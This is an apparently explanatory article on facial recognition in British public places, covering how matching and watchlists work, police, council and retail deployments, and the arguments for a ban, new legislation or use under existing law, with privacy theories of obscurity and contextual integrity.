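# Facial recognition in public places: public discomfort and the debate over consent, tracking and categorisation

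## How facial recognition in public places works and where it is used

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to identify a person or confirm their identity. Most people encounter it when they unlock a phone or go through a passport gate. Police forces, local councils, shops and property owners also use it in places open to the public, where they can check everyone who walks past a camera without asking them and often without their noticing.

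Police value facial recognition for its speed. The British Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) estimates that officers might need two weeks or more to find a suspect by traditional methods, but only a few hours or even minutes with the software. Civil liberties groups object that a search for a few wanted people has to scan everyone else on the street too.

### Confirming an identity and searching for one

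When the owner of a phone looks at the screen, the software compares the face in front of it only with the one the owner stored earlier. It computes a list of numbers from each face, called a face template, and measures how close the two lists are. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. The stored template normally stays on the phone or, for passport checks, in the passport's chip, and the owner chooses when to present their face, as the European digital-rights network EDRi explains in *Remote biometric identification* (2023).

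A passer-by has not claimed an identity, so the software has no single stored face to check against. It has to compare the passer-by's template with every template in a database, which may be a short list of suspects or a national identity register. This is called identification, or one-to-many matching, and it does not require the person to do anything. EDRi argues that "many-to-many" is more accurate for crowds, because the system scans everyone in view even when the operator is looking for one person. Operators cannot avoid this, because the software can rule out a face only by comparing it with the list.

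Remote biometric identification is the European Union's legal term for identifying people at a distance without their active involvement. EDRi explains the word "remote" with two airport examples. In the first, a traveller registers a photograph from home and then steps up to a kiosk that opens when it recognises the face. The kiosk may search a large database, but it scans only the traveller who has walked up to it. In the second, cameras on the ceiling scan everybody in the hall to pick out anyone who has not registered. The ceiling system is remote because it can scan several people who have not presented themselves and may not know they are being scanned. The term does not depend on a specific distance.

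The number of stored faces also affects how often the software makes mistakes. Suppose it mistakes one person for another once in every 60 million comparisons. A phone makes one comparison each time, so its owner will probably never see such a mistake. A street camera with 10,000 faces on its list makes 10,000 comparisons for each passer-by, so roughly one passer-by in 6,000 will set off a false alert. The figure is approximate because some faces resemble many others. One in 6,000 is also the worst case that the National Physical Laboratory, a British testing institute, found for a list of that size when it examined the police software in 2023.

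### A live system, step by step

Live facial recognition checks people's faces against a watchlist, a set of stored faces, as they pass a camera. In British policing, the watchlist consists mainly of custody photographs, which officers take after an arrest, and can include thousands of images for one operation, according to Computer Weekly. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) draws up a new list no more than 24 hours before each operation. The software turns each photograph on the list into a template. Officers then put up signs telling people they are about to enter an area where a camera will scan their faces.

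A camera on a van, a lamppost or a street sign films the pavement. The software finds each face in the video, computes a template from it and compares it with every template on the watchlist. According to Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against the practice, each comparison yields a similarity score. Only a score above a threshold set beforehand by the police raises an alert.

Most people's scores fall well below the threshold, so the system blurs their faces on the screen and immediately deletes their templates. When a score passes the threshold, the street and watchlist pictures appear together on the officers' handsets. An officer compares the two and decides whether to approach the person, who may not be the one on the watchlist.

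The BBC correspondent Sonja Jessup tried police facial recognition in London, after giving the police a photograph to add to their system. In the BBC's *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, she recounts that the handsets bleeped before she had reached the van or seen the sign. Her score was 0.7. Officers told her that they considered scores under 0.64 unreliable and that the system deleted those images. The score measures likeness on the software's own scale, so 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person.

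Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. At 0.75, Jessup would have walked past without an alert, although her photograph was on the list. At 0.5, the system would have flagged her even in poor light or with her head half turned, but it would also have flagged more strangers who look like somebody on the list. Better software reduces both kinds of mistake, but no threshold eliminates both, and *Police use of facial recognition* lets the police choose the balance.

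Policy also determines what happens to the data afterwards. In a leaflet, the Metropolitan Police promises to delete passers-by's biometric data (the measurements that could identify them) immediately and automatically if there is no alert, to keep data from an alert only where there is "a policing need for it", and to delete the watchlist after every operation. These rules limit what the police can do with a scan, but people are still scanned, because the system must compute a template before it can delete one. The technology does not enforce the rules, so an operator with the same cameras and different rules could keep every template.

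### Searching after the event and on the spot

British police use facial recognition on recorded images as well as live cameras. All forces in England and Wales use this retrospective facial recognition, which searches a database for a face after the event. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, they carry out thousands of these searches each month. The image may come from a security camera, phone, dashcam, doorbell or social media. A trained operator compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database, which the forces share, and the system returns a list of the most similar faces. The operator decides whether any of them is the right person and passes a likely match to an investigating officer for further checks. In one case, police matched footage of a man who had tried to attack a woman near a bus stop to a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier, and arrested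 him within 48 hours.

A ranked list calls for more caution than an alert because the most similar faces in a large database can look convincing even when the database does not include the person in the footage. Avoiding a false match therefore depends heavily on the two human checks.

In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone they have approached and uses a phone app to search for the face in a database. Officers usually do this when the person cannot or will not give a name. Police have used it to identify a suspected shoplifter who gave false details, and to find the address of a drunk man without identification so that they could take him home. South Wales Police and Gwent Police use such an app, and the Metropolitan Police has set up a six-month trial with a small number of trained officers on the street and in custody suites. London's mayor first confirmed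 that trial in February 2026, after repeated questions from the Green politician Zoë Garbett, according to the London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026). The person being photographed at least knows that an officer is taking a picture, and the officer has picked out one individual instead of scanning a crowd.

### Identifying, linking and categorising

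People usually think of facial recognition as a way to identify someone. For example, when a woman walks past a camera in a shopping street, the software can identify her if her face is in a database with her name attached.

The operator could also track someone without knowing her name. The system keeps Monday's template under a number. On Thursday a camera outside a clinic across town produces an almost identical template, and the software files the two together. After a month the file shows where she works, which clinic she visits and whom she meets for lunch, though the operator may still not know who she is. If a template in the file later matched a named photograph, the operator would be able to link the whole record to her name.

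Biometric categorisation software assigns a passer-by to a category based on her face. It might estimate that she is a woman in her thirties, then add her to a count or change the advertisement on a screen. It needs no stored picture of her, and it can run whether or not the operator also identifies her.

By default, a watchlist system does only the first of these jobs, identification, and only for people on the list. For everyone else, it establishes only that they did not match. It keeps no record of the woman's movements because it deletes her template, and it does not categorise her unless somebody has added software for that. These limits depend on what data the operator keeps and which functions it switches on, so the operator could change them without moving the cameras.

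Saved video weakens the first of those limits. Police who delete every live template can still search for a face in any old recordings that someone has kept. EDRi considers these searches at least as serious as live ones, because they can show where a person went and whom they met over weeks, months or years.

Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) describes street cameras that companies market as able to recognise faces and detect weapons, trespass and "aggressive behaviour", with the buyer choosing which functions to turn on. Some councils own such cameras but have never used the facial recognition.

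### From police trials to everyday use

The Met first tried live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, a large street festival, in 2016 and again in 2017. In December 2018 it scanned Christmas shoppers in central London in its seventh trial, according to The Verge Today's *UK police are testing facial recognition on Christmas shoppers in London* (2018). Wilding and Boffey later found, in *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*, that the number of faces scanned by police in England and Wales had doubled within a year to nearly five million. Ten more vans went into service in August 2025, and by that December at least 13 forces had used or were using the technology.

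More police forces are starting to use facial recognition. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned a first operation in Bath for 25 November 2026, with equipment and advice from South Wales Police. The British Transport Police began a trial at London Underground stations in August, starting at Victoria. In November 2026, the government announced a new law and an independent watchdog for police use of the technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

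Most recently, the Metropolitan Police has begun moving from vans to fixed cameras. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it ran a pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street. Staff watched the feeds remotely, which freed the vans for use elsewhere. In June 2026 the force announced, in *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*, plans for similar cameras in the West End and Soho, London's main shopping and nightlife districts, by the end of the year.

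Oxford Street, one of Britain's busiest shopping streets, is the best-known site. In August, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, was seeking permanent cameras there as part of a plan to close the street to traffic, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition cameras to be installed in Oxford Street* (2026). By October, newspapers were reporting a December 2026 start for the cameras, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a digest of surveillance news from Crow's Nest.

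"Permanent" may be the wrong word for these cameras, because the Met said in its June announcement that it could move fixed cameras as crime patterns shift. In Croydon, it switched them on only during operations, with officers on the ground. If it did the same on Oxford Street, a camera there would stay up all week but scan faces for only part of it. Police vans were already scanning faces around Oxford Circus and Bond Street station in January 2026, and the Met scanned more than a million faces in the borough of Westminster in 2025, as Campbell-Lange reported in *Commissioner hails cut in homicide rate and use of ‘facial recognition’*.

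Councils have attracted less attention, though some of their networks are larger than the Croydon pilot. Liberty Investigates found through freedom of information requests that North Tyneside council, in north-east England, runs facial recognition on 193 cameras, many of them in housing blocks. All of the cameras check faces against watchlists, and the council adds people to these lists at the request of Northumbria Police. A council document says the system is used to detect crime, find vulnerable people and "track suspicious persons and activity". The last phrase is broad enough to include following someone from camera to camera.

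Preston, in the north-west, has enabled facial recognition on 130 cameras but told the journalists that it keeps a watchlist on only one. That camera is inside a council advice centre, and the watchlist is for people banned from the town hall. It is unclear what facial recognition does on the other 129 cameras. Neither council consulted the public first.

Harlow council, north-east of London, hoped to start using facial recognition in August 2026. In 2025, Hammersmith and Fulham, in west London, announced live cameras for ten busy places, but none were working a year later. The exact number of councils using the technology is hard to establish, because three more told the website Comparitech that they used it and then told Liberty Investigates that they did not.

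Private operators use the same method with their own lists. Supermarket chains scan customers to catch shoplifters, and a Sainsbury's shop in London suspended its system in August 2026 after staff wrongly accused a man. Facial recognition is also used at some concerts and football matches. A street that looks public may belong to a company. Dezeen's *London’s King’s Cross uses facial recognition to track visitors* reported that the developer Argent acknowledged using cameras with "a number of detection and tracking methods, including facial recognition" at King's Cross, a large redeveloped district around one of London's main stations. Argent would not tell the magazine how it used the data or who had supplied the system.

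## Three positions: ban it, legislate first, or use it under existing rules

Police forces and shops began using facial recognition while people were still arguing about whether to allow it. Some campaigners and scholars want to ban it in public places. Others would accept some uses, but only after Parliament passes a law specific to the technology. The Metropolitan Police and the retailers who scan their customers use it on the basis that existing law allows them to. The British government has promised a new law but is paying for more camera vans in the meantime.

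### The case for a ban

In Britain, people do not normally have to identify themselves to a police officer unless the officer suspects them of an offence. In its response to a Home Office consultation, Big Brother Watch (2026) argued that live facial recognition reverses this principle because it checks everyone who passes the camera, whether or not they are suspected of anything. In August 2026, Big Brother Watch and seven other groups urged Nottinghamshire Police to drop its plans for the technology. They wrote in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Nottinghamshire Police on LFR* (2026) that it treats "everyone as a suspect by default". They argued that deleting the templates does not answer this objection because the intrusion happens when the camera scans the face.

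One could reply that checking people is different from suspecting them, since a ticket inspector checks every passenger on a train without accusing anyone. But the passengers chose to board, and a ticket need not identify its holder. Pedestrians are only walking down a street, and the camera scans their faces, which they cannot leave at home.

The American scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger have argued for a total ban. They point out that people can hardly hide or change their faces, that databases such as driving-licence registers already connect faces to names, and that video cameras are cheap and widespread. A government that wanted to identify everyone in public would therefore need to build little more. *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (Stark, 2019) quotes their warning that without a ban people will not know "what it's like to be in public without being automatically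 identified".

Luke Stark, a technology scholar who was then a researcher at Microsoft, went further and called for facial recognition to be controlled as strictly as plutonium. Plutonium has few uses outside weapons, such as powering instruments on space probes, and is so toxic that governments keep it under international control. Stark objects to turning faces into numbers at all, arguing that states have long used this kind of measurement to divide people into races and rank them, and that greater accuracy would not remove the problem. He compares police use of the technology to demolishing an office building with a tactical nuclear weapon. He also thinks its benefits are small, because other methods of confirming identity work just as well.

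The plutonium comparison is more useful for explaining the danger than for choosing a remedy. States can guard plutonium because it is scarce and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy face-matching software and run it on existing cameras. The argument about race also needs an extra step to apply to police watchlists, because a watchlist system does not assign people to groups, although the police still decide whose faces to look for. Stark argues that software cannot match faces without also ordering and ranking them, and readers who accept this will consider every version of the technology unsafe.

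Supporters of a ban also distrust safeguards that police forces write for themselves. The Met's policy, for example, defines serious crime as any recordable offence for which an adult could go to prison for a year or more. Big Brother Watch considers this definition so broad that it is useless as a safeguard. The force also runs every step of the system itself, so passers-by cannot easily check whether it has followed its own rules.

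### Who wants a ban and who wants a halt

Proposed bans differ in scope. EDRi wants European Union law to prohibit remote biometric identification in all publicly accessible places, whether by police, companies or anyone else. Its ban would cover recorded footage as well as live cameras. EDRi rejects every exception, comparing exceptions to drilling a hole in a bucket, but it does not object to people unlocking their own phones with their faces.

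Stark's ban would cover more of the technology, including face filters in phone apps, but would allow a few exceptions. For example, a regulator might license a device that helps people with impaired sight, as it does other health technology. Amnesty International UK opposes live use by the police, which it considers incompatible with Scotland's human rights obligations.

Big Brother Watch is harder to classify because its demands have varied. In its February 2026 consultation response, it wanted Parliament to ban live facial recognition, or at least to match the European Union's restrictions. It would let police search recorded images only for people suspected of sexual, violent, terrorism or burglary offences. It would bar councils, shops and other private companies from scanning the public.

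In statements to the press, the group often asks for less. In March, when Essex Police paused its cameras because of accuracy and bias risks, Big Brother Watch (2026) said that live facial recognition as a tool of mass surveillance "has no place in a democracy", but allowed in the same sentence that police might use it anyway. In July, Jack Coulson called in Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) for a halt until Parliament had passed strict laws. These demands are compatible, since the group would like a prohibition, would settle for European rules, and wants the police to stop until Parliament has decided.

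The Nottinghamshire letter asks for a halt "at least until Parliament has legislated", wording that groups with different aims could all sign. The signatories included Liberty, a human rights organisation that wants a pause followed by a law, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group. Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, calls live facial recognition "a major escalation of surveillance". That objection could justify a permanent ban, but in Nottinghamshire the EFF asked for an immediate halt.

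### Function creep

Supporters of a ban expect function creep, in which a surveillance system built for one purpose spreads to others. This has already happened in Britain, so defenders of the technology can't fairly dismiss the concern as only a prediction.

Immigration enforcement is the clearest case. According to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office live facial recognition adoption begins with POC at ports*, the Home Office planned a time-limited trial at ports by the end of 2025 to catch people who returned in breach of a deportation order. Version 2.0 of the Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy* also covered people wanted on warrants for immigration-related crimes. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the policy included administrative enforcement, which deals with non-criminal breaches of immigration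 rules. A month later, the department was considering cameras at transport hubs and public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

Under the October policy, officers must justify each use, restrict the watchlist and never take enforcement action on an automated alert alone. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the rules also set accuracy thresholds. Despite these safeguards, Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch considers looking for people whom nobody suspects of a crime to be different in kind.

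Officials can also reuse data they collected for a different purpose. The3million, which campaigns for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, points to earlier mistakes in the Home Office's electronic visa records. If the department drew its watchlist from the same database, an error that once caused trouble with paperwork could lead an officer to stop someone at a station. The group wants the Home Office to explain how it finds and corrects such errors before it uses the data this way.

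Police have also been able to run face searches on passport and immigration photographs, which people supplied for other reasons, since at least 2020. The number of searches has risen sharply, according to Biometric Update's *Clandestine facial recognition searches of civil databases by UK police surge*. Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to British retailers, is introducing software that can send pictures of people straight to the police without the knowledge of those pictured, according to Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026).

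In Nottinghamshire, critics worried about function creep before police started using the cameras. The Nottinghamshire Police and Crime Commissioner's *Police deploy facial recognition technology to help identify criminals* (2026) described a watchlist of people suspected of serious crimes, which could include robbery, burglary and sexual offences. The eight groups cited press reports that the force already had a list of the young people it believed were causing the most problems, some of them only 11. They feared that officers would use the cameras to find these children, many of whom the police reportedly already knew.

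The equipment is spreading as well. By November 2026, 100 Met officers were testing face searches on handheld devices (Big Brother Watch, 2026). In *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, Wilding and Dathan (2026) found that at least one force had discussed using facial recognition with live video from officers' body cameras, and with drones to identify people at protests.

The start of a new use can be hard to date. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* described a London march in May 2026 as the first protest where police used live facial recognition. Big Brother Watch had already listed earlier examples, including a demonstration against an arms fair in Cardiff.

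Some organisations have scaled back their use of facial recognition. Essex Police paused its cameras, and Sainsbury's suspended the system in one of its London shops. Ministers also recognise some limits. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect police to use the technology over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

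All of these British examples also come from a period without a specific law on facial recognition, so they support a strict law about as well as they support a ban. Anyone who argues for a permanent ban because of function creep also has to believe that a law would fail to stop it.

### The case for legislating first

In 2024, nine campaign groups told the new Labour government that no British law mentioned facial recognition and that members of Parliament had never debated its use, according to Statewatch's *UK call for serious meaningful protection from police facial recognition technology*. Parliament has passed specific rules for DNA and fingerprints, but for facial recognition police rely on their general common-law powers, within limits set by data protection, human rights and equality law. The Home Office's *IE LFR Legal Mandate* bases live facial recognition on powers the department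 considers implied by the Immigration Act 1971, which predates the technology.

The Nottinghamshire letter's signatories consider this incompatible with the rule of law, which requires laws to be clear and accessible. A Nottingham resident who wanted to know when the police may scan her face would have to read the force's own policy, work out which general laws apply and guess how a court might combine them. With a statute, she could read the rules directly, and her member of Parliament would have had a vote on them.

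Lawyers have doubted the existing legal basis for years. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the University of Essex researchers Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed the Met's early trials and thought it "highly possible" that a court would find them unlawful. The Court of Appeal ruled against another force, South Wales Police, in 2020.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, led the call for a moratorium in 2019. It published *Beyond face value* (2019) just as the High Court approved South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, a judgment the Court of Appeal later overturned. Carly Kind, who then led the institute, responded that the technology "may be lawful, but that does not mean its use is ethical".

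Norman Lamb, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, wanted no further trials until the government had introduced a legislative framework. The committee also wanted guidance on how to run trials and a system to oversee and evaluate them. It was concerned partly about evidence, because a police force that designs, runs and reports on its own trial has an incentive to call it a success.

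Gikay (2026), a scholar at Brunel University, supports legislation that would let police continue to authorise some uses themselves but require independent approval for those that need closer scrutiny. For example, a force might approve its own search for a burglar but have to apply to an outside body before scanning a protest. Gikay would also introduce graded rules for searching other public bodies' databases and set up an independent regulator to enforce standards. People who believed the police had wronged them could take their complaints to a single place.

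A coalition of campaign groups wants the law to limit police to uses of facial recognition that are "strictly necessary and proportionate", according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. Police would have to show that they could not find the person by less intrusive means (necessity) and that finding that person justifies scanning everybody else (proportionality). A search for a kidnapper might pass both tests, while a search for a shoplifter whose address the police already have would fail the necessity test.

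The law may also need to cover more than faces. Tony Eastaugh, who used to oversee police use of biometrics and public cameras as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called for more policy attention and regulatory oversight of systems that recognise voices, body odour and the way people walk. If Parliament regulated only face matching, police could avoid the rules by identifying people by their walk instead.

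Those who want a law disagree about what the police should do until it is in force. Akiko Hart, Liberty's director, said the Met should "pause their use of the technology, not expand it" (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). The government first announced a legal framework in July 2025 and confirmed in May 2026 that a police reform bill would contain it, but forces have kept using the cameras throughout.

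### Whether a law would restrain police or entrench the cameras

EDRi fears that a law with exceptions could be worse than no new law. The first draft of the European Union's AI Act would have banned live identification by police, with several exceptions that EDRi warned could become a "blueprint" for mass surveillance. Under vague rules, opponents can still argue in court that nothing authorises the cameras, but they lose that argument in any case where a statute permits the cameras.

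Big Brother Watch warns that governments could also loosen a law without drawing attention to it. If Parliament allowed live facial recognition only for offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years, a later government could bring lesser offences within the rule by raising their maximum sentences. The group wants the law to name the offences instead. It also points to Hungary, whose government passed a law letting police use live facial recognition to identify people at LGBT events. The group considers this a breach of the AI Act.

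A later Parliament could repeal a ban, but only by an open vote. A statute with a fixed list of offences would offer the same protection, provided that ministers could not add to the list by themselves. The present arrangement offers much weaker protection, since the Home Office could extend its immigration policy by publishing a new version.

A new law would change little if Parliament merely told police to act proportionately and left them to decide what that meant. The government's November 2026 proposals rely on the word "proportionate", but they also include a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force.

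Some supporters of legislation also insist on a halt until Parliament has voted, because once the cameras are in place, it would have to decide whether to take them away from officers who have come to depend on them. While the Home Office was still consulting the public on the new law, the government announced a fivefold increase in live facial recognition vans. Big Brother Watch reported widespread concern that the expansion was already a fait accompli.

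### The case for using it under existing rules

Nottinghamshire Police described facial recognition as "just another tool to fight crime". When the Home Office announced its proposals, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, called the technology a step change "in the tradition of fingerprints and DNA". The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

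Supporters also rely on two safeguards that police forces already apply. Deleting unmatched templates protects passers-by from a lasting record of their movements, and having an officer review each alert protects anyone the system flags.

The argument about delay is harder for supporters of a halt to answer. If police had stopped using live facial recognition when the government first announced a law in July 2025, they would still have been waiting in November 2026. The Croydon pilot, which led to 173 arrests, would not have taken place. Some of those suspects were wanted for rape and kidnap, and officers would have taken longer to find them, or might not have found them at all. Campaigners can reply that the government caused this delay. Leicestershire Police used the technology at a music festival in 2015, and Parliament has had more than ten years since then to pass a law. A halt might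 also give ministers a reason to act faster.

Retailers can make a similar case. Shop owners may already refuse entry to people who have stolen from them or attacked their staff, and security guards try to remember those people's faces. Software does this more reliably, and an early warning may help staff avoid a confrontation. Facewatch says more than 125 businesses use its system. The retailers' case depends on existing law allowing such use, but Big Brother Watch maintains that data protection law forbids shops to scan customers for these purposes without consent.

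Few people now defend the existing rules as satisfactory. The Home Office calls them a "patchwork", and even Basu spoke of the need for proper legal safeguards and independent oversight. In practice, supporters of this position now argue that existing law is good enough for police to keep using facial recognition while Parliament writes better law.

### The comparison with an officer's memory

Much of the case for existing rules depends on a comparison with ordinary police work. Before a patrol, an officer might study photographs of 20 wanted people, then look for them in the street. The officer glances at hundreds of strangers, recognises none and forgets most of their faces by the end of the shift. Nobody argues that this requires an Act of Parliament. A camera with a watchlist also compares passers-by with pictures of wanted people, and it deletes the other faces faster and more completely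 than the officer forgets them.

The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that looking for wanted faces in a crowd is wrong in itself, but it is much less convincing when the numbers are large. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras during the Croydon pilot, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). With 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the software would have made 4.7 billion comparisons, more than any police force could make from memory.

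Scale also changes which searches are worth making. Officers have limited time, so a force has to choose whom to look for, normally people wanted for serious offences. Adding another face to a digital watchlist takes almost no extra work. Human memory used to limit how many people the police could look for, even without a written rule, and facial recognition cameras remove that limit.

An officer's memory is also hard to share. A security guard may recognise a shoplifter at one supermarket, but guards at other shops may not. Facewatch, by contrast, can alert staff at several businesses in an area to the same person, and police can load the same watchlist into ten vans and scan ten streets at once.

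Big Brother Watch uses the comparison with human officers to argue against the police. It says that police looking for known individuals in known places could use "spotter cards" with photographs of those people, or officers with an exceptional memory for faces. The group makes this point about face searches on officers' phones, but it also applies to some live operations. Scanning a crowd is hard to call necessary when these methods would work. If the camera is needed because they would fail, it is doing something officers could never do, so the comparison no longer shows that the public has already accepted it.

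Police can still argue that a more powerful method may be worth having because it finds people officers would miss. That is a good argument, but it depends on the technology's results, not on its resemblance to an officer's memory. The comparison with fingerprints and DNA is not decisive either, because police normally take those from suspects or crime scenes, not from everyone who walks down a street, and Parliament has passed specific laws about both.

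### Where the positions part

The three sides agree on the basics of how the technology works, but disagree about whether a scan lasting a fraction of a second harms someone who never hears about it. The answer depends on how much privacy people can expect in a public place. They also differ over consent. EDRi believes that people cannot freely consent to a scan they must accept in order to use a street, while the police do not rely on consent as their legal basis.

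Stark's argument depends on whether software can match faces without sorting people into groups. The police argument about delay depends on how many offenders officers would have missed without the cameras, and on how often the system leads them to stop the wrong person. Both sides claim public support. The Home Office found "strong support" for the technology in its consultation, while the groups that wrote to Nottinghamshire Police expected many local people to oppose it.

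## Whether people can be private in public: anonymity, tracking and protest

People walking down a street let others see their faces. Defenders of facial recognition can therefore argue that a camera records nothing those people had kept secret, just as a police officer looking at them sees nothing secret.

American courts have often reasoned this way. In Katz v. United States (1967), the Supreme Court excluded whatever a person "knowingly exposes to the public" from the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In United States v. Knotts (1983), it held that drivers cannot expect their movements on public roads to be private. Hartzog and Selinger (2015) point out in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* that the Court wrote in the next sentence of Katz that the Constitution may protect what someone tries to keep private, even in a place open to the public. Later judges mostly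 relied on the earlier sentence about public exposure.

Philosophers also neglected privacy in public. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, Nissenbaum (1998) blames this partly on the habit of dividing life into public and private realms, which makes the idea sound like a contradiction. The division is not always clear, since a living room is private compared with the street but public compared with the bedrooms.

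Suppose a woman goes to a fertility clinic on Tuesday, prays at a mosque on Friday and joins a protest on Saturday, and there is a street camera at each place. Dozens of people see her at each one, so none of her visits is secret. There are several arguments that she still has some privacy to lose.

### Being seen and being identified

The simplest reply is that strangers who see the woman do not know who she is. The legal scholar Kimberly Brown writes that people who obey the law expect to go about their daily lives without strangers being able to identify them. Someone waiting for a bus outside the clinic sees only a woman in a green coat. Software that matched her face to a named photograph would link that sighting to her name, and could then link it to her employer and address.

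The Century Foundation, an American think tank, argues that democracy depends on people being able to worship and protest anonymously.

But people have never been fully anonymous in public. A colleague might be sitting in the clinic's waiting room, and in a village almost everybody would recognise her. A police watchlist system will not identify her unless she is on the list. The distinction also does not cover tracking people without naming them.

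### Obscurity

Hartzog and Selinger offer a broader account based on "obscurity", the difficulty of finding or understanding information. Information that is open to everyone can still be fairly safe if collecting it would take more effort than anyone is willing to make. Northeastern University's *Introduction to Identification Technologies* gives the example of police who have a suspect's picture from a security camera but no name. Tracing a stranger from a picture is hard, which usually protects everyone else as well.

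Without facial recognition, anyone who wanted to know how the woman spent her week would have had to follow her for seven days or find witnesses who remembered her face. Following her would have taken several people, who must have picked her out in advance. Her visits are no more public now, but one person at a desk could discover them by using software to search recordings from the three cameras.

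This account explains why people might object to a machine doing what a police officer may do by eye. Hartzog and Selinger compare facial recognition with number-plate cameras. Hardly anyone minds if an officer notices one car's number plate, but a system that records hundreds of thousands of plates can reveal drivers' habits.

Obscurity protects fugitives as well as patients, so a search is not wrong merely because it reduces someone's obscurity. Hartzog and Selinger accept that the concept is mainly descriptive. In their view, most disputes about government surveillance are about how difficult surveillance should be, and the usual remedies, such as warrants and encryption, work by making it more difficult.

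The two scholars' call for a ban on facial recognition also rests on a prediction about how people and governments will behave. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues that even harmless uses accustom people to the technology and help make mass surveillance nearly inevitable. Someone could accept everything they say about obscurity and still think a strict warrant rule would be enough.

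### The norms of the setting

Nissenbaum's own answer is contextual integrity, the theory that the collection and sharing of information should be judged by the norms of the setting in which people gave it (Nissenbaum, 2004, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*). Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that norms of appropriateness cover what people may be expected to reveal in a given setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about an illness but not about a salary. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go next, so the doctor may consult a specialist but may not call the patient's employer. Since every part of life has such norms, being in a public place does not mean that "anything goes".

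The theory explains the cases of the clinic and the mosque well. The clinic's staff know why the woman has come, and the other patients who see her are expected not to tell anyone. The congregation knows that she prays there. If a camera operator passed either fact to her employer, the operator would break the terms on which she let people see her, even though she never hid.

The rally is a harder case because she went there to be seen. Protesters want passers-by, reporters and ministers to notice them, and police officers have long watched marches in person. But the two sides dispute whether the norms of protest also allow the police to compile a list of everyone present, so appealing to those norms cannot settle the matter.

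Norms can also shift. If cameras scanned the same high street for ten years, people might come to expect it, and the theory would then seem to give them less reason to object. Nissenbaum's partial defence is that she does not rely on custom alone. She draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that each sphere of life has its own standards of justice, and she considers public surveillance an injustice.

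Some evidence suggests that people judge facial recognition by its setting. Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024), in *Face Recognition*, describe a study by Seng and colleagues, who showed 314 people short descriptions of 35 uses of the technology. In one, an unnamed operator tracked people at a public event for no stated reason. Participants found the same use more useful, and were more comfortable with it, when the stated purpose was public safety and law enforcement. This supports Nissenbaum's view that context matters, but it also helps the police, because a law enforcement purpose made the scanning more acceptable.

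### What linked sightings reveal

A single sighting of a woman outside a clinic reveals little about why she is there. She might be a patient, a nurse or someone on the way to the shops. If her face appears there every second Tuesday for three months, she is unlikely to be just passing by, and sightings elsewhere may rule out her being a nurse. Linking sightings therefore provides information that no single picture contains. It can also lead to false conclusions, since a woman who drives her sister to the clinic would leave the same trail as a patient.

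The combination of places can single her out even if the records don't include her name. Suppose that, in a city of a million people, 1,000 pass the mosque's camera that week and 5,000 pass the rally's. If the two groups were unrelated, about five people would appear in both (1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.005). Someone who knew that the woman had been at the mosque and the rally could narrow a million records to about five, then check which of those people had also been to the clinic. The real overlap would be larger, because people who live near each other go to the same places, but a few more known sightings would again reduce the number of matches.

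People objected to having their information assembled in this way long before facial recognition was common. In 1990 the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a database for marketers covering about 120 million Americans, with their addresses, household incomes and likely purchases. Nissenbaum recounts that an estimated 30,000 people wrote to protest, and that the companies cancelled the database in January 1991 but insisted it would not have violated anyone's privacy.

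For passers-by who set off no alert, immediate deletion resolves the worry that police could link separate sightings of the same person. A live system can't compare a face template from Saturday with one from Tuesday that the police have already deleted.

Deletion protects people on the watchlist less, because each alert shows where they were and when. It also doesn't prevent later searches of saved video, and EDRi warns that such searches would make it harder for journalists to meet their sources. And at the rally, the police may need only one match, linked to nothing else, to learn that somebody on their list is there.

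In the South Wales Police case, British judges accepted that scanning a face engages the right to private life even if officers discard the data at once.

### Location records in the US Supreme Court

In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court accepted a version of the argument about linking. Police investigating a series of shop robberies had obtained a suspect's phone-mast records without a warrant. The records gave his approximate position about 101 times a day, within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. The Court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", even though many of those movements are in public, and that obtaining seven days of records was a search.

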